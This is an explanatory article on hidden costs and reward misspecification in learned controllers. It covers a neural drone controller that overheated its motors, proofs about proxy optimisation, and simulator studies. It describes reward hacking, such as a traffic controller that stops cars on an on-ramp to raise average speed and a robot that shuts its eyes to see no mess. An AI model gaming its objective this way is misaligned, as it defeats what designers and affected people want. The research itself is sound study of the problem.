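# Hidden costs in learned control: how a controller can meet its objective by using up what nobody measured

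## What a hidden cost is, with a drone as the example

A controller is the rule that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors, valves or brakes. Engineers call the controlled machine the plant, which can be a robot, a car, a battery or an office building's chillers. For most of control engineering's history, a person wrote the rule and adjusted a handful of numbers in it. In learned control, the designer instead states an objective, which is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, along with any limits on it. A computer then trains the controller by searching for the one that scores best.

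A hidden cost is a loss that the designer cares about but the objective leaves out. Energy use is the obvious example. Others are heat, bearing wear, and the time other drivers lose behind an over-cautious car. "Hidden" means absent from training, so a loss that a meter on the workbench can show is still hidden if the objective has no term for it.

Wasteful controllers existed before machine learning, but the waste is harder to notice when a controller is learned. A person who tunes a machine by hand usually has it in the room and can smell a hot motor. Training mostly takes place in a simulator, which doesn't model heat unless a programmer has included it. A small racing drone at Boston University is a good example because researchers there measured both how well it flew and how much current it drew.

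### The drone and its controllers

A quadrotor has four propellers and no rudder or flaps, so it tilts and turns only by running some propellers faster than others. The pilot uses the sticks to set a target rate of rotation, in degrees per second, about each of three axes (roll, pitch and yaw). A gyroscope measures the actual rates, and the innermost controller sets the power of the four motors to shrink the difference. Koch, Mancuso and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Attitude Control*, call this the inner loop, to distinguish it from the outer loop that handles the mission, such as flying from waypoint to waypoint.

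The usual inner-loop controller is PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It computes a command as a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A quadrotor needs three weights for each of three axes, or nine in total.

In *Neuroflight*, Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) replaced PID with a small neural network. Its six inputs are the error on each axis and the change in each error since the previous reading. Its four outputs are power settings between 0 and 1, one for each motor. The network has 1,344 adjustable weights, far too many to set by hand, so the team used reinforcement learning, which trains the network by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward.

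At each time step the network reads its inputs, issues motor commands and receives a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that commands with better consequences become more likely. What it maximises is the sum of the rewards to come,

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Researchers in the field call the controller a policy; the two words mean the same thing here.) Battery charge can influence $R_t$ only if some part of the reward depends on it. If none does, two policies that fly identically get identical scores, even when one of them drains the battery three times as fast.

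An untrained network would crash a real drone, so the team trained in simulation. The simulator fixed a model aircraft's centre of mass one metre above the ground, so the aircraft could rotate but not travel. Each episode, a training run from start to reset, lasted 30 simulated seconds in steps of one millisecond. During it, the program commanded a random rotation rate, then no rotation, then another random rate. Training ran for 333 episodes and took about eleven hours on a desktop computer. The motor model was crude. It converted each command into a target rotor speed and sped up or slowed down the rotor to meet it, but it did not include electrical current or temperature.

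The team then loaded the network onto NF1, a 432-gram racing drone, and an experienced racing pilot successfully flew loops, rolls and flips with it.

### What the flights used up

The team knew that electrical load could be a problem. Koch and colleagues explained that when a controller switches its commands rapidly, the circuit that drives each motor keeps changing the motor's speed, which pulls excess current through the windings. The windings heat up, their insulation can fail, and the bare wires then short and burn out the motor. An earlier reward that counted only tracking error had produced networks that constantly corrected themselves, much like a PID controller with its weights set too high. So the team added rewards for small changes in command and for low power, and in simulation the step-to-step change in commands fell by 88 per cent.

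Later Neuroflight work went further, using a five-term reward that Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) set out in full in *How to Train your Quadrotor*. Its designers did consider the motors, despite the problems that came later. One term penalized the largest jump in any motor's command, and another rewarded low average power once the aircraft was close to the commanded rate.

The flight comparison comes from a companion paper, *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues flew a PID controller tuned by a standard recipe, the best Neuroflight network, obtained from its makers, and ten networks of their own. They trained these ten using a method they called CAPS, which adds a smoothness penalty for quick changes in the controller's commands. The table gives their averages. "Roughness" is their measure of oscillation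 in the motor commands, which rises when the oscillations are larger or faster.

| Controller | Error, simulated (deg/s) | Error, in flight (deg/s) | Current, in flight (A) | Roughness, simulated | Roughness, in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| CAPS | 9.26 | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

In flight, Neuroflight followed the pilot's commands about as well as PID did. The gap of 0.18 degrees per second is probably too small for a pilot to feel. But Neuroflight drew 2.8 times the current. If a pilot could use all the charge in the 1.5 ampere-hour battery from NF1's original specification, the drone would fly for about four minutes with Neuroflight and about eleven with PID. The motors also overheated with Neuroflight, and the testers had to cut those flights short to avoid destroying the motors.

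The exact figure of 22.87 is somewhat uncertain because it rests on a single network and shortened tests. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore and colleagues also describe it as coming from a hover test, which may not match the manoeuvres behind the other rows. A careful repeat might find a ratio of two or four, but it is unlikely to find no difference, given the hot motors.

Before any flight, a designer would have had only the simulated columns. The manoeuvres differed between simulation and flight, so values can only be compared within a column. Neuroflight has the lowest simulated error of the three controllers, well below PID's. The table has no column for simulated current because the simulator could not produce that data. A designer choosing by simulated tracking error would therefore have picked Neuroflight, the controller that overheats.

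The CAPS networks cut the current to 4.86 A, nearly 80 per cent below Neuroflight and well below PID too. They also tracked worse, with an error of 9.28 degrees per second compared with Neuroflight's 5.19. Mysore and colleagues considered anything under 10 acceptable for real flight, though that might be too much error for a racing pilot and probably wouldn't matter to someone photographing roofs. The lower current was not due to the smoothness penalty alone, because the team had also replaced the five-term reward with a much simpler one.

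*How to Train your Quadrotor*, by the same researchers, rebuilt the reward in a different way, gave the network more information about the aircraft's motion and trained it on commands closer to what a pilot sends. Those networks averaged an error of 4.20 degrees per second while drawing 5.86 A, better than the PID controller on both measures. The current varied a good deal (±3.10 A), but at least some of the accuracy lost with CAPS seems specific to that method, and a better objective could recover it.

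Mysore and colleagues suspect that the earlier rewards for smoothness had not worked because training had fitted the network too closely to the simulated aircraft, so its good behaviour did not carry over to the real one. That is probably part of the reason, but most of the oscillation was already present in simulation. By their measure, Neuroflight was eleven times as rough as PID there, 3.23 against 0.29, and moving to hardware only raised its roughness to 4.3. The oscillation did no harm in the simulator because nothing there could overheat, so a network could look finished despite it.

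Neural-network controllers have become easier to try on ordinary drones since those flights. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes one that runs on off-the-shelf hardware as a module inside PX4, a popular open-source autopilot. More people can now repeat the Boston group's success and, presumably, run into the same motor trouble.

### Three ways for a cost to stay out of training

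Sometimes no sensor records the cost. In their 2019 tests, Koch and colleagues put a multimeter in line with the battery while the drone idled. The network drew 0.67 A and PID drew 0.60 A, a difference that looks harmless. They left power measurement in flight for later work. Their flight logs held gyroscope readings and pilot commands, which could not have revealed a problem with current. The published results from 2020 list error, current and roughness, but mention motor heat only in remarks about how it affected the tests.

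A sensor can also record a cost that the objective leaves out. By the time of the CAPS flights, the team was measuring current in flight, but neither the Neuroflight reward nor the CAPS objective had a term for it. A cost that people record and review but keep out of the objective is a monitored cost. This arrangement can be sensible, because a person who sees 22.87 A can conclude that something is wrong and go back to training. It stops being sensible when the current is still recorded but nobody reviews it.

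*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) makes a related distinction between observing an effect and recognising it as harmful. In its example, a robot's sensors register the scratch it has made on a wall, but nothing in its model marks scratches as undesirable. Similarly, if a designer adds a current sensor to a drone, someone still has to decide that high readings are bad, and how bad, before training can take them into account.

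A cost can also be hidden by a poor proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. Neuroflight's designers cared about current, heat and motor life. In simulation they could compute the size of the jumps in the motor commands and the average power commanded, so they based reward terms on those. Of the three situations, this is probably the hardest to catch on paper, because the objective appears to cover the problem. A reviewer checking a list of possible costs would have found a reward term matching "motor wear" and moved on to the next item.

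A proxy can fail because it measures the wrong thing, or because it measures roughly the right thing but carries too little weight. Neuroflight's reward may have had both problems. Mysore and colleagues point out that its five terms conflicted and were on very different scales. The penalty for jumpy commands could never exceed 100 points per step, while the bonus for low power went up to 1,000 and the penalties for forbidden outputs used a multiplier of a billion. Smoothness therefore had much less influence on training than these other terms.

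The fix depends on why the cost is hidden. If no sensor records it, someone has to install one or build a model of the loss. If the reading exists, the designer has to decide whether to include it in the objective or put it on a chart that people check. If the reading is a poor proxy, someone has to compare it with the real quantity on real hardware, which for NF1 meant flying the drone and measuring the current.

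### Side effects, reward hacking and malfunction

AI safety researchers have an older name for much of this, "negative side effects". The field's use of the term goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who listed it among five practical research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains many things a robot might break, and listing them all may not be feasible. They argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. They credited an earlier, informal discussion of the same problem under the heading of "low impact agents".

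A drone's own motors fit that description if "environment" means everything outside the policy, as it formally does in reinforcement learning. But the standard examples are mostly of damage to the surroundings, such as broken vases, scratched walls, and pedestrians splashed by a self-driving car driving fast through a puddle. "Hidden cost" is a more convenient term here because it covers wear on the machine and wasted energy as readily as a broken vase.

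*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made the idea precise enough to compute. Each of its small test worlds has a reward function $R$, which the learning program receives, and a performance function $R^*$, which the program never sees and which scores what the designers want. In the world for side effects, the program loses a point per move and gains 50 for reaching a goal, with a box in its way. The short route pushes the box where it can't be moved back, while a longer route leaves it movable. The short route scores higher on $R$, but $R^*$ also deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall or 10 for one in a corner. Two standard learning algorithms learned to score well on $R$ but did poorly on $R^*$. The hidden cost here is $R - R^*$. Nobody can calculate it for a real drone, because $R^*$ exists only as what the designer would have wished for.

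Leike and colleagues gave reward hacking a separate test world, under the name "reward gaming", and it is worth keeping separate from hidden costs. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the intended goal is scored. In the standard example, from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes and leaves the office dirty. With a hidden cost, the machine does the job but causes a loss somewhere else. NF1 turned when the pilot told it to turn, and its tracking score was accurate.

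Poor proxies make this distinction less clear. While looking for a reward that would calm the motors, Koch and colleagues tried penalising the number of oscillations in the commands. Without a penalty on the size of the oscillations as well, the result could be something like a slow square wave, with the commands jumping between two levels. It had few oscillations, as the reward specified, but was not smooth. This is a small example of reward hacking, in which the hacked term was itself meant to prevent a hidden cost. Amodei and colleagues also count proxies that fail under strong optimisation among the sources of reward hacking, so some cases will be both hidden costs and reward hacking.

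Malfunction is easier to separate from a hidden cost. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failure from their account of side effects, and the drone illustrates a likely reason. A worn bearing also makes a motor draw extra current, but replacing the bearing fixes the problem. Replacing all four motors would not have fixed NF1, because the same network would have sent them the same jittery commands. The cause was the trained policy, and the aircraft was in working order, at least until a winding burned out and the hidden cost became a malfunction.

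Neuroflight's makers trained dozens of networks, but only one proved controllable on the real drone. The others' failures were obvious as soon as somebody tried to fly them. The one network that flew well enough to keep overheated its motors. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects are relatively easy to identify when they stop a machine from finishing its task, but hard to spot at design time when they leave the task intact.

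## Why optimisation uses up what the objective leaves out

Suppose a designer scores the controller of an office cooling plant on room temperature alone. Training may produce a controller that starts a second chiller to remove the last tenth of a degree of error, using extra electricity to improve its score slightly. This is exchange, in which the controller gives up a good the objective omits to gain on the objective. Training may also produce a controller that keeps the room at the right temperature by heating and cooling the same air at once, which uses extra electricity without improving the score. This is indifference, in which the controller wastes the omitted good because nothing in the objective discourages waste.

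The difference matters because ending an exchange reduces performance, so someone has to decide whether a tenth of a degree is worth the power. Ending waste doesn't reduce performance on the objective, but the waste is hard to notice.

### Waste in the simplest possible plant

Mysore and colleagues built a very simple problem to check that jittery commands do not come only from complicated physics. The plant is a single number, which the controller must move to a goal. At each step the controller reads the remaining distance, $s$, and issues a command, $a$, which shifts the number by exactly $a$. There is no noise or inertia. The ideal rule is $a = s$, which covers the whole distance in one step and then stops.

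Standard training algorithms did not find this rule and instead produced something close to an on-off switch. It gave a large command in one direction whenever the number was below the goal and in the other direction whenever it was above. A switch like that never settles. If every command has size 1 and the number starts half a unit below the goal, it keeps jumping between half a unit above and half a unit below.

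The oscillation gained nothing, since the ideal rule tracks better with less effort. The objective did penalise it somewhat, because hopping around the goal leaves some tracking error, but that penalty was evidently too weak to train the oscillation away. Mysore and colleagues suggest that oscillation learned early acts as a local minimum, a rule that no small adjustment improves, so training stays there. When they added their smoothness penalty, the learned rule came much closer to $a = s$.

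On harder problems, adding the same penalty and checking whether the score falls can roughly distinguish waste from exchange. On a simulated four-legged robot trained with a common algorithm, PPO, the penalty cut the roughness of the commands by about three quarters, and the average reward rose from 3,735 to 4,257. The eleven trained controllers in each group varied enough that the rise could be chance, but there is no sign that the roughness had improved the reward. On a swinging pendulum trained with another algorithm, DDPG, the penalty cut roughness by 85 per cent, but the reward worsened from −146 to −188 because removing that roughness made the controllers slower to reach the goal.

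Mysore and colleagues also noticed that networks learned rougher behaviour when they could issue commands much faster than the plant could respond. This is likely because a slow plant averages out rapid commands. Two command sequences with the same average then produce nearly the same motion and score, even if one alternates violently.

### What the last improvement costs

With the controller reduced to one adjustable number, the same plant allows exact sums. Let $x$ be the distance from the goal, and let the command $u$ be proportional to it:

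$$x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), \qquad u(k) = -K\,x(k), \qquad x(0) = 1$$

The number $K$ is the gain. Each step multiplies the distance by $1-K$, so $x(k) = (1-K)^k$, which shrinks to zero for any $K$ between 0 and 2. Let the objective be to minimise the summed squared error, and let the hidden cost be the summed squared effort. Both are geometric series:

$$\sum_k x(k)^2 = \frac{1}{K(2-K)}, \qquad \sum_k u(k)^2 = \frac{K}{2-K}$$

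| Gain $K$ | Error (in the objective) | Effort (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 1.099 | 0.538 |
| 0.9 | 1.010 | 0.818 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.1 | 1.010 | 1.222 |
| 1.5 | 1.333 | 3.000 |

A gain of 1, the ideal rule from the toy problem, gives the smallest error. With $K = 0.9$ the controller stops slightly short at each step, and with $K = 1.1$ it overshoots by the same amount. The squared errors are identical, but overshooting takes 49 per cent more effort. Gains of 0.5 and 1.5 also give equal errors, but 1.5 takes nine times the effort. An objective that counts only error ranks the two controllers in each pair equally, so which one a designer gets depends on where training started and when it stopped.

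In the rows from 0.5 to 1, error falls in exchange for more effort. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.7 takes about 0.9 extra units of effort for each unit of error removed. That figure rises to 3.2 between 0.7 and 0.9, and to 18 between 0.9 and 1. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 1 reduces the error by 1 per cent and increases the effort by 22 per cent.

The steep price at the end has a general cause. At the bottom of a smooth valley the ground is flat, so a small step away from the best setting hardly changes the objective. The hidden cost has no reason to be flat at the same place. Writing $\delta = 1-K$ for the distance from the best gain, the two sums near $K=1$ are approximately

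$$\text{error} \approx 1 + \delta^2, \qquad \text{effort} \approx 1 - 2\delta$$

Backing off by 0.01 adds about 0.0001 to the error and saves about 0.02 of effort, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1. The ratio grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. So even if a designer values saving effort only slightly, there is a point short of the optimum beyond which further accuracy is not worth the extra effort. Training on error alone goes past that point and stops only where the error is lowest.

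There are two exceptions, though neither can be relied on. If the best setting lies against a hard limit, such as a motor at full power, the objective may still be improving when the controller reaches that limit, so the last gains are worth more. The setting that is best for the objective may also happen to minimise a hidden cost.

### From one number to many

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more drastic version of the problem in an online discussion. When the objective depends on only some of the variables a system is optimising over, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

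In the one-number plant, effort rises to 1 and stays there, because once the controller reaches the goal in a single step, more effort can't reduce the error. That value isn't extreme. Extreme values arise only when every additional sacrifice still improves the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled that situation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and proved what happens in it.

Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about, collected in a state $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The person's utility $U(s)$ strictly increases in each attribute. Because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ is continuous and also strictly increases in each attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The robot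 then moves the world through feasible states, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 applies when the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and the world settles at some final state as the robot acts. In that state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value.

If an attribute that the proxy leaves out were still above its minimum in the final state, lowering it slightly would reduce the cost $C$ and free some resources. The proxy would not change, because it does not depend on that attribute. Using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes would then give a feasible state with a higher proxy value, so the final state could not have been the best one for the proxy.

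Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad, since an unmentioned attribute might matter so little that a person would willingly give it all up. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the outcome is bad: for every level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Under this condition, for any proxy and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually pushes true utility down to that level or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is some proxy for which the robot can avoid this loss.

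Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase takes up. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, then, under a few technical assumptions, the set is compact. The robot keeps increasing the attributes in the proxy, gaining less and less utility per unit of resources, and takes those resources from attributes that the person values more and more as they become scarce.

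Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leaves out the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

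| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

For the first half of the optimisation, the proxy and true utility both rise. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls. The last 1 per cent of improvement in the proxy uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being, and true utility falls by 12 per cent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in true utility for every pair of attributes the designer might have chosen.

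The table shows exchange, but the model also allows waste because it doesn't restrict the robot's route. The robot may destroy a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, with such a robot, a person can't guarantee a better result than by switching it off immediately. They therefore add an efficiency assumption, which rules out waste, before deriving remedies such as revising the proxy at regular intervals.

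Many control problems violate Theorem 1's assumption that giving up any attribute always frees something for the others. The one-number plant violates it at $K = 1$, and so does a battery that is already full by morning, because faster charging brings no benefit. Where a measured goal can be fully met, exchange stops once it is met, and only waste can increase the hidden cost further.

### How bad the end state has to be

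The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts Theorem 1 and objects to the use of compactness to explain why proxies fail.

One objection is that Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and a floor may prevent that. In Neth's example, a person cares about the sum of happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so true utility ends at about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, a utility of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, a utility of 4, even though no beauty remains. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

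Many quantities in engineering have a floor. A battery can't hold less than zero charge, and a motor's condition can't get worse than burnt out. These floors rule out the unlimited losses in Theorem 2, but burning out a motor is still a serious loss.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes many reasonable utility functions. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, every state allowed by the resource constraint is at least that good, so the condition requires the whole set of allowed states to be compact. But the condition ignores the lower bounds on attributes, so this set extends downward without end and cannot be compact. To show that such utility functions should not be excluded, Neth compresses the utility in the happiness example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. Maximising happiness goes exactly as wrong as before, but the compactness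 condition now fails.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start.

Together with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that a state that is best for the proxy is never best overall, though it may still be better than the present one. Actual Balance implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. Neither condition requires utility to be unbounded, and Actual Balance depends only on how a person ranks states, not on the utility assigned to each.

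Actual Balance is the easier condition to apply to a machine that already works. The starting state is the plant under its current controller. The designer asks whether the total loss of something the objective omits, such as motor life, would be worse than keeping that controller. For most machines the answer is obviously yes.

The weakness of both conditions, as Neth says, is that they concern only the long run. They place no limit on how long the good period lasts. In the recommender example, someone who stopped halfway would have got the best available result and had no reason to suspect the proxy.

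### Objectives that mention everything

An obvious response to these theorems is to leave nothing out of the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what can still go wrong if the objective rewards every attribute people care about but trades them off at different rates than people do.

Their answer depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where increasing any attribute requires reducing another. Cross and colleagues proved that, if the feasible states are bounded, then for any level of human value, some objective of this kind brings human value to that level or below under strong enough optimisation if and only if some state on the frontier is worth that little to people. In their example, a restaurant's software optimises for the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. One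 point on the frontier has the largest possible number of meals and no satisfaction. Some objective that strictly increases in both quantities is highest at exactly that point.

Cross and colleagues show that such objectives are possible, but stress that they have not shown them to be likely. Doing so would require assumptions about which objectives designers and training tend to produce. An objective that strictly rewards every attribute always leads to the frontier, where by definition nothing is wasted. Including every attribute therefore removes indifference, at least for a perfect optimiser, but the optimiser can still exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

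The one-number plant behaves the same way. If the designer adds a penalty of $\rho$ for each unit of effort, the best gain satisfies $\rho = (1-K)/K^2$. Any positive penalty, however small, puts the best gain below 1 and rules out the wasteful settings above 1. The size of the penalty sets the trade-off between effort and error. Raising it from 0.12 to 90 lowers the best gain from 0.9 to 0.1, at which the controller barely moves, and raises the error from 1.01 to 5.26.

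### The traffic and insulin experiments

These theorems assume perfect optimisation and unlimited time. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied real, limited training algorithms. They defined a "true" reward for each of four simulated tasks and trained neural networks on nine proxies that departed from these rewards. Since they could compute both rewards, they could see whether the true reward fell as the proxy rose. They then repeated the training with more capable controllers, mainly by making the networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

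In the best-known task, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of them, and the trained network controls the acceleration of a few. The true reward was based on average commute time, and one plausible proxy used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars, but the proxy did not count the time lost by the people stuck on the ramp.

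The switch from merging to blocking was sudden. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, meaning that beyond some network size the behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen only merging and a reasonable score.

In the insulin task, the controller reads the blood glucose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and chooses a dose. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerous glucose levels. It omitted the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues made keeping that cost low the true reward, to represent a patient who cannot easily pay. Larger networks lowered the risk further by using more insulin. At \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks used so much extra insulin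 that its cost exceeded the savings from the visits they prevented.

Blocking the ramp is reward hacking, because average speed was supposed to measure traffic flow and stopped doing so. The insulin controller is instead an example of a hidden cost, because it did its stated job better but at a financial cost that its objective left out. Whether that cost was too high depends on who pays it, and a well-insured patient might prefer the larger network.

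As networks grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five it fell through a phase transition. Pan and colleagues sort the proxies by type, and the results roughly match what the theory would predict. Four proxies kept the right terms but gave one of them too little weight, and only one of these four lowered the true reward. Underpenalising acceleration in traffic, for instance, made no difference. The other five replaced or omitted a term, or measured it in only part of the road network, and four of these lowered the true reward. Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that leaving something out is more dangerous than getting its weight somewhat wrong.

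The exception among those five was an Atari game in which the player flies a plane. The proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and survived long enough to collect more points from checkpoints. Surviving longer improved both the proxy and the true reward, so the two did not conflict.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways, and some of those results look more like indifference than exchange. In traffic, they let the network choose its acceleration in finer steps, and the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More accurate infection data in a pandemic task had a similar but weaker effect. With larger networks, however, the proxy reward generally rose as the true reward fell, as it would in an exchange. Longer training on the Atari game, with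 a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, followed the same pattern as the recommender example. Both rewards improved at first, and then the true reward declined.

### What later work found in the same simulators

Several groups have since reused these environments, mostly to test remedies, and their baseline measurements add detail. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared each proxy-trained controller with a reasonable existing one, which in traffic was the standard model of human driving. They count a result as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the existing controller's, the same criterion as in Actual Balance. The table gives median true rewards, where closer to zero is better.

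| Task | Existing controller | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, training on the proxy did worse than not training at all, by a factor of 25 in the traffic task. The same kind of training did well when the reward was right (last column), so the tasks were not too hard.

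For glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the roles that Pan and colleagues had assigned to health and cost. Their proxy prioritised the money spent on insulin, and their true reward was the patient's health. Optimising this proxy damaged health, just as optimising Pan and colleagues' health-based proxy had run up costs. The problem therefore did not come from a defect specific to either measure.

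The size of an omission also matters. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) list the weights for the pandemic task in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The proxy gives infections a weight of 10, the severity of restrictions 0.1 and abrupt changes of policy 0.01. The true reward also includes political cost with a weight of 10, so the missing term weighs as much as the largest term in the proxy. Pan and colleagues saw larger networks impose restrictions early, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but it incurred the political cost that the proxy left out.

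These proxies were all reasonable choices. Laidlaw and colleagues found that each one was positively correlated with the true reward under the existing controller. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation broke down only after training, in situations that the existing controller almost never produced. Human drivers hardly ever stay stopped on a ramp, so data on human driving could not have shown how well average speed tracks commute time when someone does.

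Pan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks some positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards survived training, although the true reward had fallen. Both can be true because they compared repeated runs of a single controller. If its faster runs are also its better runs, the correlation is positive, even if every run is worse than a simpler controller's would have been.

The faults in such a proxy can be confined to a small part of what the controller does. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started with proxies that led to very poor behaviour and learned corrections from simulated human preferences between pairs of runs. They argue that a proxy can produce terrible behaviour and still need correcting for only a few transitions (steps from one situation, through an action, to the next).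 On their benchmarks, repairing the proxy took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Most of the designer's proxy could stay, and the errors lay where it assigned high reward to behaviour nobody had seen from a controller.

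## Listing what a controller can use up, worked through for driving

To apply Neth's Actual Balance condition, a designer has to name something the objective leaves out, which requires listing everything the controller could use up. The designer should write this list before training, because people have little reason to look for faults once a controller scores well.

Suppose a car's designer rewards the driving policy only for progress along the route and penalises only collisions. Published reward functions often have only a few more terms. The one in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has four parts: distance gained along the lane, speed, a penalty for straying from the lane's centre, and a bonus or penalty at the end for finishing, crashing or leaving the road.

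### Energy and materials

The designer can start the list at the plant's boundary by writing down everything that enters or leaves the car during a drive. Electricity or fuel goes in. Heat comes out of the motor, brakes, tyres and cabin, and the car also loses energy to the air it pushes aside. Exhaust, tyre rubber and brake dust leave as well. Energy is conserved, so if the outgoing energy adds up to less than the battery supplied, something is missing from the list.

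Rough sums show which entries are large. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, simulated a 1,500-kilogram electric car travelling at up to 8 metres per second (29 km/h). At that speed its energy of motion is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1500 \times 8^2 = 48{,}000\ \text{J} = 48\ \text{kJ}$$

With their figures for rolling resistance and air drag, holding that speed takes about 173 newtons, so 48 kJ would keep the car cruising for nearly 280 metres. Friction brakes turn all 48 kJ into heat at every full stop. If the motor acts as a generator during braking and recovers 65 per cent, the efficiency Sabaa and Emam assumed, a stop still wastes about 17 kJ, enough for nearly 100 metres of cruising. A progress reward discourages needless stops only because they take time.

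Published rewards differ in how they treat energy returned to the battery. The electric-bus reward in *PriEco-DRL* (2026) penalises energy use but gives no credit for recovered energy, so it overstates the energy a stop uses. The truck reward in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) multiplies force by speed and time. As written, the formula can go negative, so it treats all the kinetic energy lost in hard braking as returned to the battery and understates the energy a stop uses.

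### Parts that wear out

The next entries are the parts that will eventually need replacing, each listed with what shortens its life. Friction wears down brake pads, heat and high current age a battery, and constant small corrections wear out a steering motor. The cause is more useful than the part's name because it connects the part to the controller's commands.

Tyres are a good example. In the simplest tyre model, a tyre slips sideways in proportion to the cornering force $F$, so the rubbing work per metre grows with $F^2$. On a given bend, $F$ itself grows with the square of the speed $v$:

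$$\text{rubbing work per metre} \propto F^2 \propto v^4$$

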